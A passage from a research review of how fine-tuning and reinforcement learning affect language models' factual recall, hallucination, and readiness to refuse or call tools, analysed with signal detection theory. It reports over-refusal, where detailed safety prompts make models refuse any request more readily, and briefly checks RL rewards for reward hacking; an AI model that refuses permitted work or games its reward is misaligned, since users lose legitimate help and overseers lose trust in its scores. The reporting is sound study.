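| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but some sampled answer is | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% |

The capital of Toledo District in Belize was MaybeKnown. The model sometimes gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan, the national capital.

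The two lower categories, WeaklyKnown and Unknown, are the least certain. WeaklyKnown must include some lucky guesses, and 170 failed attempts cannot prove that a fact is absent from the model. But the Unknown label predicted later performance well, since no fine-tuned model in the main comparison answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

### What learning new facts does to old ones

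Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of Unknown facts. The model learned these facts much more slowly than the others. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point.

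After 50 passes the model had learned everything, and the Unknown examples had done real damage. With an even mix of known and Unknown facts, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8%. A straight line fits the results across all the datasets well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the dataset made up of Known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same share for Unknown examples. In the even mix, learning every Unknown example raises U from 0 to 0.5, which should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points, the same as the observed fall. The pattern also appeared, more weakly, on seven kinds of question absent from the training data.

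Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three newer models, using only the two extreme categories, HighlyKnown and Unknown. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts from each. Accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93% within two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. When they left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with losses of 11 to 12 points.

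Training only on facts a model recalls perfectly has a drawback too, because it may make less secure facts harder to recall. It cut the small Qwen model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from roughly 16% to 5%, while training on the mixture left it at about 14%. In the 2024 experiment, training on MaybeKnown facts also gave better overall accuracy than training on HighlyKnown ones (43.6% against 40.5%), mostly because of better results on MaybeKnown test questions.

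### Learned guessing or interference

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support, which would be a change in behaviour. Alternatively, storing new facts might interfere with similar facts already in the weights.

Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations by inventing places and assigning them to real countries. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million name-like places reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points from its peak, while learning coded places never reduced it by more than 4, however many there were. With 10,000 places, at four increasing levels of resemblance to real names, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points.

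A simple model of memory accounts for this ordering. Let k be the internal representation of a subject, u the direction that stands for an answer, and W the memory. The score of answer y for subject x is u_y · W k_x. One training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, changes the score of y for an old subject h by

η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × [k_j · k_h]

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two subjects overlap. Suppose that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by 2 for Bergadena itself, and that all the k vectors have length one. For an Italian city with an overlap of 0.7, the same step raises Greece's relative score by 1.4. With an overlap of 0.45, it raises it by 0.9. If the model previously favoured Italy by 1, the first city moves to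 Greece and the second stays where it was.

These results are hard to explain if training on new facts simply teaches a model a general habit of guessing. They are still consistent with a narrower habit, since a model could learn to guess about places with ordinary-looking names but not about places with codes.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the wording of a question also matters. After they trained a small Qwen model on a reasoning task about unfamiliar people, accuracy fell by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

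Their experiment also helps to show whether the old facts disappear. To control which facts the model had seen, they invented 3,000 people, taught the model about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining, and used half of those for testing. When all the facts of one kind in the fine-tuning data, such as the university a person attended, were new to the model, accuracy on that kind fell by more than half. Accuracy fell less when the data also contained familiar facts of the same kind.

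In a harsher test, the first four-fifths of the fine-tuning data consisted of new facts and the last fifth of familiar ones. The model ended up nearly as accurate as one trained only on familiar facts. Accuracy was lower when the same familiar facts were mixed in throughout. Since the final fifth contained none of the test facts, the model must have retained those facts while training on new ones. At least in this case, much of what looked like forgetting was a failure to recall facts the model still held.

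### Ways to limit the damage

Stopping early and removing unknown facts both worked in the original experiment. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and further training no longer reduced it. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell to about 36%.

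Kaplan and colleagues tried training only some of the weights. A language model alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Training only the feed-forward layers had nearly the same effect as training everything: the model learned 94% of the new facts, and accuracy on held-out facts ended at 78%. When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and held-out accuracy ended at 93%. The paper's appendices are inconsistent about whether training all the attention weights is restrictive enough or whether a developer must train just one of the matrices within them.

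The recommended method for a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts is a form of self-distillation. The model first trains on known facts for one pass, and a frozen copy of it becomes the teacher. The model then trains on all the facts, with a penalty on the KL divergence between the teacher's output and its own. It learned almost as many new facts as it did without self-distillation, and held-out accuracy fell by only about 2 points from its peak. LoRA and penalties on changes to the weights did not come close to this result.

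Self-distillation's advantage was smaller on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. Standard SFT lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation. But much of the SFT drop reversed a gain from early in the same training, so accuracy fell only 2.6 points below its level before training.

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also stop it from saying that it doesn't know an answer. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on three sets of facts it had not seen. Human graders then judged its replies to other questions it should not have been able to answer. The original model reliably replied that it didn't know, but after standard fine-tuning on any of the three sets, it never did. One fine-tuned version, when asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025 (Pope Francis's),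 replied "The death of a 14-year-old boy".

Their remedy is to train a random subset of the weights and add a KL penalty on copies of the training examples with invented names in place of the real ones. The model learns a fact about one person without changing its response to the same question about someone else. It responded that it did not know the answer in 95% to 98% of cases and still learned nearly all the new facts.

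### How much data, and how familiar

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of training facts and how well the model already knew them. They gave five Llama models incomplete statements of each fact in 21 wordings, and sorted the facts by how often the model completed them correctly. Models trained on 1,920 facts did up to 14 points worse than models trained on 240. Training made one pass through the data in batches of eight, so the larger dataset also meant 240 weight updates instead of 30. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more facts from that of more training.

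The damage depended heavily on familiarity. In one set of runs on Llama 3 8B, moving from 240 to 1,920 facts cut accuracy from 55.3% to 45.0% when the model had never completed the training facts correctly. When it had completed them correctly 25% to 50% of the time, accuracy went from 59.3% to 58.8%. The next table gives results for the larger dataset, averaged over several runs:

| How often the model had completed the training facts | Test facts it had completed up to 25% of the time | Test facts it had completed over 75% of the time | Average of all five test groups |
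|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 16.1% | 83.5% | 45.5% |
| Up to 25% | 40.1% | 84.2% | 52.7% |
| 25–50% | 36.6% | 90.7% | 57.5% |
| 50–75% | 27.2% | 91.7% | 55.2% |
| Over 75% | 24.3% | 93.2% | 53.9% |

Accuracy in the second column ranges from 16% to 40%, even though every row starts from the same base model and uses the same test facts. Training on barely familiar facts seems to help a model retrieve other barely familiar facts, while training on facts it knows very well mainly helps it retrieve other well-known facts.

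Ye and colleagues then restored some of the tuned weights to their original values, starting with those that had changed the most. Restoring 20% of the weights undid about 92% of the total change. It also raised accuracy from 45.0% to 54.8% in the model trained on unknown facts, and from 58.8% to 62.2% in the model trained on facts it had completed 25–50% of the time. They conclude that up to 90% of the updates are unnecessary for improving knowledge.

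That figure does not apply to every dataset. Restoring 40% of the weights still helped the model trained on unknown facts, but it reduced another model's accuracy from 57.7% to 6.9%. With 60% restored, every model scored below 2%. By then about 99% of the change from fine-tuning was gone, so each model was very close to the base model, which could complete many of these facts when prompted with a suitable sentence. The near-zero scores probably reflect a failure to answer in the expected form. If so, the useful part of the training was a small change in how the model answers questions, and much of the rest made its facts harder to recall.

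### Known and unknown claims in ordinary responses

Real training examples are rarely single facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to the individual claims in OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers. A second model wrote five questions about each claim, and Qwen3-4B-Base answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

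They then built three training sets with the same prompts and the same number of refusals, but with different shares of known claims. After training, each model wrote biographies of 500 people:

| Known claims in training | Refusals | True claims | Share of claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Training only on known claims, instead of an even mix, cut false claims from roughly 6,500 to 2,500 but also removed more than a third of the true ones. Much of the drop in false claims came from the model refusing to write about people it knew little about. The biographies it did write had about as many true claims each as those from the model trained on the even mix. Becker and colleagues therefore describe the result as a more cautious policy, not better factual writing at equal coverage.

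Accuracy was almost the same with 50% known claims as with none, so it did not fall steadily as it did in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues. However, the responses in the set with no known claims were also shorter.

### Reinforcement learning on factual recall

These experiments all used SFT, which can put new facts directly into the training data. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own answers, so it might improve recall without supplying the facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three post-trained models of seven or eight billion parameters. The models had to answer briefly, without written reasoning. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with the reference and gave a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if wrong. Training used GRPO, with five answers per question and eight passes through the data.

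The researchers also removed test questions that repeated a fact from the training set. For each test question, they found up to ten similar training questions and used a language model to check whether any of them asked for the same fact. This reduced the Natural Questions test set, which consists of real search queries, from 3,610 questions to 3,300.

They compared RL with three other methods, covering the four combinations of on-policy or off-policy text and positive-only or contrastive training. SFT imitated the reference answers, and rejection fine-tuning used fresh samples from the current model in each round. DPO trained the model to prefer the reference answer to its own most common wrong answer. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions and on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects:

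| Method | Natural Questions: Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | PopQA: Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% | 23.5% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| SFT | 29.5% | 25.4% | 23.7% | 29.5% | 25.7% | 22.1% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.7% | 25.3% | 27.0% | 27.8% | 25.9% | 21.2% |
| DPO | 30.5% | 23.1% | 22.9% | 24.5% | 21.3% | 17.8% |
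| RL | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% | 31.4% | 27.5% | 22.3% |

Across the three models and four datasets, RL raised accuracy by an average of 27% relative to its starting level. The gains were 54% to 62% on Natural Questions but 10% to 21% on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, where the models started at 4% to 5% accuracy, two of the three got slightly worse.

Yang and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to its combination of fresh samples and negative feedback. This explanation fits the results on Natural Questions, where no other method came close to RL's gain, better than those on PopQA, where SFT achieved most of RL's gain and, on Qwen, nearly all of it.

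The result holds for more than one algorithm and model size. PPO did about as well as GRPO, and RL raised Qwen 2.5 72B from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. Training on one dataset also improved accuracy on others, apart from SimpleQA. Taking the most common of 32 answers from a model without RL training gave only a small gain, as one would expect if the right answer was present but rarely the most common.

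Some of the measured improvement may come from answers that are easier to grade. The same model supplied the training rewards and the test grades, so the researchers had people check 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after. The grading model never accepted an answer that the human graders rejected, which is good evidence against reward hacking. But it rejected 11 correct answers before RL and only 5 afterwards. Accuracy in these samples rose from 45% to 59% by the model's grades, but from 56% to 64% by the human grades. The samples are too small for a reliable correction, but they suggest that the reported gains overstate the improvement in recall.

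### Which answers RL recovers

To see where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before RL, then looked at the questions the original model had got wrong with greedy decoding. On Natural Questions, RL corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples and about 84% of those with at least 65. Even when none of the samples had been correct, it corrected 6% to 13%.

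They also divided the training questions in this way and trained separate models on subsets of equal size:

| Correct answers in 128 samples before RL | Share of the full gain recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3–64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

The questions with no correct samples made up only about 18% of the original training data. The paper's summary describes them as driving about 83% of the gain, but each group's percentage measures how much of the gain training on that group alone recovered. The three percentages add up to 184%, so they can't be read as shares of a whole. Combining the first two groups recovered the full gain, on average.

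A model can learn from questions it has failed 128 times because its success rate on them may still be above zero. It answers each question 40 more times during training, and training on other questions can make a correct answer more likely. The average reward on these questions started near zero and climbed steadily.

### Does a narrowing gap show that the fact was stored?

Yang and colleagues conclude that RL mainly redistributes probability among facts the model already has, rather than adding new ones. They base this partly on the pass@k curve. After RL, the model scored as well with one or two answers per question as it had with 16 to 32 before. The gap between the scores before and after RL was much smaller at 256 answers per question.

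A narrowing gap is weak evidence of storage, because more samples also produce more lucky guesses. Pass@k also can't exceed 100%, so two rising curves tend to converge as they approach that limit. According to the paper, success in 128 samples is not meant to prove whether a fact is stored.

The filtered test set provides better evidence. The training data did not contain the tested facts, so the models could not have learned them from the rewards during RL. The ban on written reasoning also makes it unlikely that the models worked out the answers in several steps. Because the questions were so varied, much of the improvement most plausibly came from facts learned in pretraining.

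The filter leaves two other possible sources. It removes a test question only if a training question asks for the same property of the same subject, so questions with the same answer can remain. The filtering model's instructions give the example of asking who wrote the Harry Potter series and who created Hermione Granger. Rewarding "J.K. Rowling" for one could make it a more likely answer to the other. Training might also teach the model which answers are common. If many questions about people's occupations have the answer "politician", a model can improve by guessing it more often, without recalling anything about the person in the question. This could explain why SFT did so well on PopQA, although better recall could too.

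Researchers could control for guessing by adding questions about invented people, like those in the experiment by Dang and colleagues, with the same mix of answers as the real questions. The model could not have seen facts about these people, so any improvement on held-out ones would have to come from better guessing. Subtracting that from the improvement on real people would give a cleaner measure of recall. The lack of improvement on SimpleQA suggests that RL does not help when a model has very little relevant knowledge, but SimpleQA is only a partial substitute for this control because its answers are also hard to guess.

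### When RL teaches a model something false

RL can add information about the questions used for training. If a model guesses a capital at random and receives a reward, the reward indicates that the guess was right, and repeated updates can make that answer permanent. The rising rewards on questions with no correct answers in 128 samples could therefore reflect some learning as well as recall.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that models can learn false statements in a similar way. They used RL to train six models to answer factual questions with written reasoning, and rewarded only the final answer. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and still earn a reward for naming the right mountain. The update then makes the whole response more likely, including the error.

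To measure the effect, the researchers turned false statements from rewarded responses into multiple-choice questions, with the false statement as one of four options. After the update, the models chose the false statement more often, by an average of 4.83 percentage points. For false statements that the models had produced on questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. Whether the model had retracted the statement in the same response made almost no difference.

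After the update, the probability that the models would write these false statements in response to the original question, without a list to choose from, also rose sharply. There was no comparable rise for the held-out statements.

The models had produced all of these falsehoods themselves, so in one sense RL only redistributed probability here too. But it still made them more likely to treat something false as a fact. The models that Yang and colleagues trained wrote only short answers, so rewards could not reinforce false statements made on the way to an answer.

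## Experiments that separate a tendency from an ability

Tracking individual facts through training shows whether a model can still recall them. But many of the changes developers want affect when a model acts on what it knows, for example by refusing a request or calling a search tool. If a model searches on more of the questions that need a search after training, it may have become better at recognising those questions, or it may now search more often whatever the question. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, provides separate measures of these two changes.

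### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory starts from two rates. The hit rate H is how often the model acts when it should, and the false-alarm rate FA is how often it acts when it should not. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½(z(H) + z(FA))

Sensitivity, d', measures how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence it takes for the model to act, and is positive when the model tends not to act and negative when it acts readily. Balanced accuracy, in the table below, is the average of the hit rate and the rate at which the model correctly doesn't act.

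| Model | Hits | False alarms | d' | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | +0.5 | 67% |
| Eager | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 67% |
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |

The cautious and eager models have the same accuracy and the same sensitivity, but the cautious model should act more often and the eager model less often. The neutral model shows how little either can gain from a change of criterion alone. With a d' of 1, no criterion gives a balanced accuracy above 69%.

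In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found two models that had similar scores but made opposite errors on When2Call, a test of whether a model calls a tool at the right times. Google's gemma-2-9b scored 65% and rarely called the tool, even when it should have. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 64% and called the tool on most examples, including many where it should not have.

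### Does the theory fit language models?

If the theory fits, changing the pressure to give one answer should move the criterion (c) and leave sensitivity (d') unchanged. Laubrock (2026) tested this in *Represented but misread* by asking models from six open families whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Telling the models that 80% of the texts came from an AI, instead of 20%, moved c by 1.19 on average and d' by 0.14. In a third of the comparisons, c did not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. The separation is approximate, so a small change in d' after training is not enough to show that the model's ability changed.

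The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally in both kinds of case. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on factual questions, using the probability a model gave to its own answer as the evidence. The evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones in all 42 conditions. Unequal spreads can make a pure change of criterion look like a change in sensitivity. Suppose the evidence averages 1 with a spread of 1.5 when a model should act, and 0 with a spread of 1 when it should not. If the model acts whenever the evidence exceeds 1, its d' is 1.0. If it lowers that threshold to 0, its d' falls to 0.67, although it can still tell the cases apart as well as before.

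The AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random case where the model should act shows more evidence for acting than a random case where it shouldn't. Calculating it requires a graded score for each answer, not just the answer.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit, so a lower c here means more refusals. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. Replacing vague instructions with explicit ones that also covered what to do when unsure lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d' stayed at about 2.4. The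 more detailed prompts increased refusals of unsafe requests mainly by making the models more likely to refuse any request. The three proprietary models responded to only about 30 requests each, so their individual figures are rough.

### Questions with the same facts and opposite answers

A test of when to act can still confuse reluctance with ignorance if the cases for and against acting require different facts. Dong and colleagues built a set of questions, FLIPACT, to prevent this. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, gives the goal of returning things to normal, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. The questions come largely from groups of four:

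| | Humidifier (adds 2) | Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (−2) | Yes, +2 | No, −3 |
| Dangerously wet room (+3) | No, −2 | Yes, +3 |

All four questions require the same knowledge of what the two machines do. A model that ignores the state of the room will give the same answer to both humidifier questions, and one of those answers will be wrong.

The numbers in the cells are evidence scores. If v is the distance from normal and m is the tool's effect, the score is

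ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

which is how much closer to normal the tool brings the room. The right answer is Yes when ΔU is above zero. Language models judged what each tool does and how strongly, and this rule then computed the answers to all 1,880 questions.

For each of 44 open models, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of Yes answers at each score:

P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and the crossing point τ, where the curve reaches 50%, measures the criterion. With a = 0.5 and τ = +2, a model approves a tool 50% of the time if the tool helps by 2 and about 12% of the time if it harms by 2. If τ moves to 0 and a stays the same, those figures become 73% and 27%.

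Sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family, for example from 0.34 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.58 for the 32-billion-parameter one. It also agreed with d' on three of four existing tests of when to act. The criterion showed no such pattern. Of the 21 models whose criterion the fit estimated well, 18 were too reluctant to say Yes, but two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. A model's criterion on FLIPACT did not reliably predict its criterion on other tests.

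The curve describes the answers poorly, though. The median model said Yes to 13% of questions with a score of −1, 40% at 0, 43% at +1 and 46% at +3. Models responded to whether a tool points the right way and hardly at all to how much it helps. In nine of the 21 models, the share of Yes answers never reached half, so τ for those models is a point on the fitted curve that the data never reached. Dong and colleagues therefore rely on τ's sign and rank, not its exact value.

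### Distilling a model from its own steered copy

Dong and colleagues then tried to move the criterion, τ, without changing sensitivity, first by steering. They found the steering direction by contrasting a model's activations on the questions it answered Yes with those on the questions it answered No, regardless of whether the answers were correct. They chose the steering strength that moved τ furthest while keeping sensitivity close to its starting value.

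The steered model then served as a teacher for the same model without steering. LoRA training taught this student to match the teacher's next-word probabilities at the start of each answer. Training used 940 questions, and testing used the other 940, which shared no tools or situations with the first set. Since the teacher supplied only probabilities for a one-word answer, the training text had almost no room for new facts. In a control condition, the teacher was steered with a random vector of the same length.

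*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why such training works. It found that a student trained on a steered teacher's outputs develops a similar shift in its own activations, even when the steering direction is random and produces no recognisable trait. The effect was weaker and less consistent with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, so the results below may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

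The table gives each model's results on the held-out questions. It also includes separate students that Dong and colleagues trained on the correct answers.

| Model | Training | Sensitivity a | Criterion τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.47 | +2.33 | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | Steered copy | 0.55 | −2.11 | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct answers | 1.09 | −0.02 | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 0.75 | +1.88 | 65% |
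| Qwen3.5-9B | Steered copy | 0.73 | +0.86 | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Correct answers | 1.22 | +0.18 | 83% |
| gemma-3-12b | None | 0.36 | +2.17 | 59% |
| gemma-3-12b | Steered copy | 0.35 | +0.30 | 61% |
| gemma-3-12b | Correct answers | 1.56 | −0.41 | 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | None | 0.59 | +3.47 | 59% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Steered copy | 0.42 | +0.19 | 62% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Correct answers | 1.16 | +0.08 | 79% |

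Distillation from the steered copy made all four models more likely to say Yes. The shift was more than twice its statistical error in three of them and just under twice in gemma-3-12b. Accuracy rose by only a few points, as one would expect if the models' tendency to say Yes had increased but their ability to tell good uses of a tool from bad ones had not.

None of the changes in sensitivity was statistically significant, but this does not show that sensitivity stayed the same. An equivalence test, which checks whether a change is small enough to ignore, put the change within ±0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b but was inconclusive for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Mistral's estimate fell from 0.59 to 0.42, which would be a substantial loss if real. Sensitivity was also stable partly because the researchers chose a steering strength that preserved it.

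The random direction moved τ at most a fifth as much as the real one. This was a weak control, because the real direction changed the gap between the model's scores for Yes and No 8 to 40 times as much as a random direction of the same length. Dong and colleagues therefore scaled up two random directions per model until they disturbed the answers as much as the real direction did. Four of the eight left τ about the same, and the other four made the model give the same answer to everything. They ran this stronger check on steered models, without distilling new students from them.

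### A preference for the word "Yes"

A model that has become more likely to act and a model that has come to favour the word "Yes" give the same answers to these questions. Dong and colleagues distinguished the two by reversing the question, for example by asking whether using the tool is a mistake. A model that is more likely to act should then answer "No" more often.

Distillation mostly made the models more likely to answer "Yes", and had less effect on their tendency to act. After distillation, Qwen3-8B approved the tool 30 percentage points more often under the original wording but 11 points less often under the reversed wordings, where "Yes" meant rejecting it. Averaging the two changes gives a shift towards acting of about 9 points, and half the difference between them gives a shift towards "Yes" of about 20 points. In Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, nearly all of the change was a preference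 for "Yes".

The same problem affects measurements taken before training. Dong and colleagues reversed the questions for 16 models and found that four had seemed reluctant only because of a preference for "No". The other 12 remained reluctant after the researchers corrected for any such preference.

### Six other tests

The students also took six tests they had not trained on. Four require a Yes or No answer, for example on whether a problem contains enough information to solve it or whether one step of a recipe must come before another. When2Call offers four possible replies, and a test from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) accepts free text.

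In all 23 combinations of model and test that could be scored, c moved towards acting. The AUC, available for five of the tests, changed by no more than 0.012, and every change was statistically equivalent to zero within ±0.02. This is stronger evidence than the slopes on FLIPACT that sensitivity did not change. On QuestBench, the test about missing information, Qwen3-8B's d' rose by 0.72 while its AUC fell slightly, so the apparent gain in sensitivity came from unequal spreads in the evidence.

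The shifts ranged from 0.13 to 1.97 on the Yes-or-No tests, but only from 0.04 to 0.21 on When2Call and the BFCL test, where the answers contain no "Yes". To see whether anything beyond a preference for "Yes" had carried over, the researchers trained two more students from a teacher whose only change was a higher score for "Yes". On When2Call and the BFCL test, the steered teacher's students shifted further than the "Yes" teacher's students in every run. For Qwen3-8B, however, the "Yes" teacher alone produced half to three quarters of the shift. Some wider readiness to act seems to have transferred, but the effect is small and the evidence comes from only two models.

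The shift raised balanced accuracy on every test where the model had been too reluctant to act, by up to six points. Where the model had been too ready to act, the shift usually lowered accuracy, in most cases by four points or less. Mistral-Small-24B lost almost ten points on When2Tool, another test of when to call a tool, because it already called the tool nearly every time it should and the shift added only false alarms.

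A developer would therefore need to measure the criterion on the specific task before deciding which way to push. In a separate experiment with steering alone, Dong and colleagues always pushed five models towards acting, and accuracy fell in 12 of 25 combinations of model and test. When they used 50 labelled examples from each test to choose the direction and strength, accuracy fell in only one. On tests with a fixed answer word, the much simpler method of adding a constant to that word's score did about as well as steering.

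### What correct answers add

Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity in all four models and accuracy by 17 to 24 points. It also brought τ close to zero, so it changed both tendency and ability. Students trained on shuffled answers became less accurate, which shows that the gain came from the correct answers and not just from practice with the format.

The improvement did not carry over to the other tests, where sensitivity rose for some models and fell for others. Some of the improvement may come from learning FLIPACT's own conventions, such as counting a tool that slightly overshoots as a wrong choice. Training on the correct answers also used a learning rate 20 times higher than distilling the steered copy did, and the lower rate may be one reason distillation left sensitivity nearly unchanged.

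Distilling from a steered copy can improve test scores when the steering direction comes from a different contrast. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, contrasted a model's attempts that reached the right answer within a length limit with all its other attempts. Distillation raised an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average score on four sets of competition mathematics problems from 67.6% to 71.9%, and its pass@12 on programming problems from 65.7% to 70.9%. The model received no worked solutions, only a direction based on which of its own attempts had succeeded, so elicitation is the most likely explanation. A direction taken from contrasting short and long correct attempts also helped, which suggests that part of the benefit came from reaching an answer sooner.

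### Combining one model's pretraining with another's fine-tuning

Signal detection separates a tendency from an ability within one model. An older approach separates the two phases of training by taking each from a model of a different size. In emulated fine-tuning, which Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, the score of each possible next token is

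log p(large base) + log p(small tuned) − log p(small base)

The last two terms capture how fine-tuning changed the small model, and adding them to the large base model's term applies the same change to the large model. In terms of probabilities, this means multiplying the large model's probability by the ratio of the small model's probability after fine-tuning to its probability before, then rescaling so the results add up to one.

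Suppose someone asks for the capital of Burkina Faso, and treat each possible continuation as one token:

| Continuation | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio | Large base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouagadougou | 10% | 45% | 4.5 | 19% | 85.5% |
| Bobo-Dioulasso | 10% | 45% | 4.5 | 1% | 4.5% |
| Another question | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | 80% | 10% |

After fine-tuning, the small model answers the question, but it can't identify the capital. The large base model can identify the capital but usually continues with another question. Combining the two models usually gives the right answer.

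Mitchell and colleagues tried this with three families of models from 2023, pairing small models of about 7 billion parameters with large ones of 65 to 180 billion. Combining the large model's pretraining with the small model's fine-tuning produced nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that came from using the large fine-tuned model itself. The reverse combination mostly improved helpfulness. This fits the view that facts come mainly from pretraining.

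The grading is the weak point. GPT-4 judged both factual accuracy and helpfulness, and it agreed with paid annotators on whether a response contained a factual error only 61% of the time. GPT-4 found errors in about half of those responses, so guessing would have produced roughly 50% agreement. When the researchers examined 30 of the disagreements, they agreed with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This suggests that GPT-4 was more accurate than the annotators, but its scores still contain a good deal of error. A larger base model also has advantages besides knowing more facts, since it is better at reasoning and at following a long text.

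### Teaching in one style and testing in another

The remaining design tests whether a model that learns something while behaving in one way can still use it when behaving in another. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on two tasks at once, with an opposite style for each. For example, the model might learn to answer questions about events in 2024 in plain text and to solve a lookup puzzle in bold. They then asked it to do each task in the other style. To solve the puzzle, the model had to turn two symbols into numbers, subtract one from the other and find the result in a table of colours. The instructions never mentioned the subtraction, so the model had to learn it from the examples.

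Nearly all of the learning on both tasks carried over between bold and plain text, and between hesitant and confident wording. But a model that had learned to answer the questions about 2024 after writing out its reasoning got worse at answering them immediately as training went on. Writing out reasoning can help a model recall a fact, so this style was part of the ability and not just a way of presenting it.

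The results for chess puzzles were less clear. Even switching between bold and plain text caused a substantial drop in performance, and late in training the model kept improving in the style it had practised but got worse in the other. Chess differs from the other tasks in several ways, including answer length, so difficulty may not be the cause.

About half of the questions on 2024 were about events before gpt-oss-120b's training data ended. The model may already have known those answers, which would make transfer between styles easier. It also often ignored requests to switch styles, because it had learned to associate each style with a task instead of with the instruction. The researchers excluded results from the point where it complied less than half the time, which removed most of the chess data on reasoning.

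## Comparing models before and after post-training

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained a model specially for the test, usually with one method and a small dataset. Developers post-train their models with several methods in turn and far more data. To study the effects of this post-training, researchers compare checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from before and after it. Many developers of open-weight models release both checkpoints, so outsiders can compare them without training anything.

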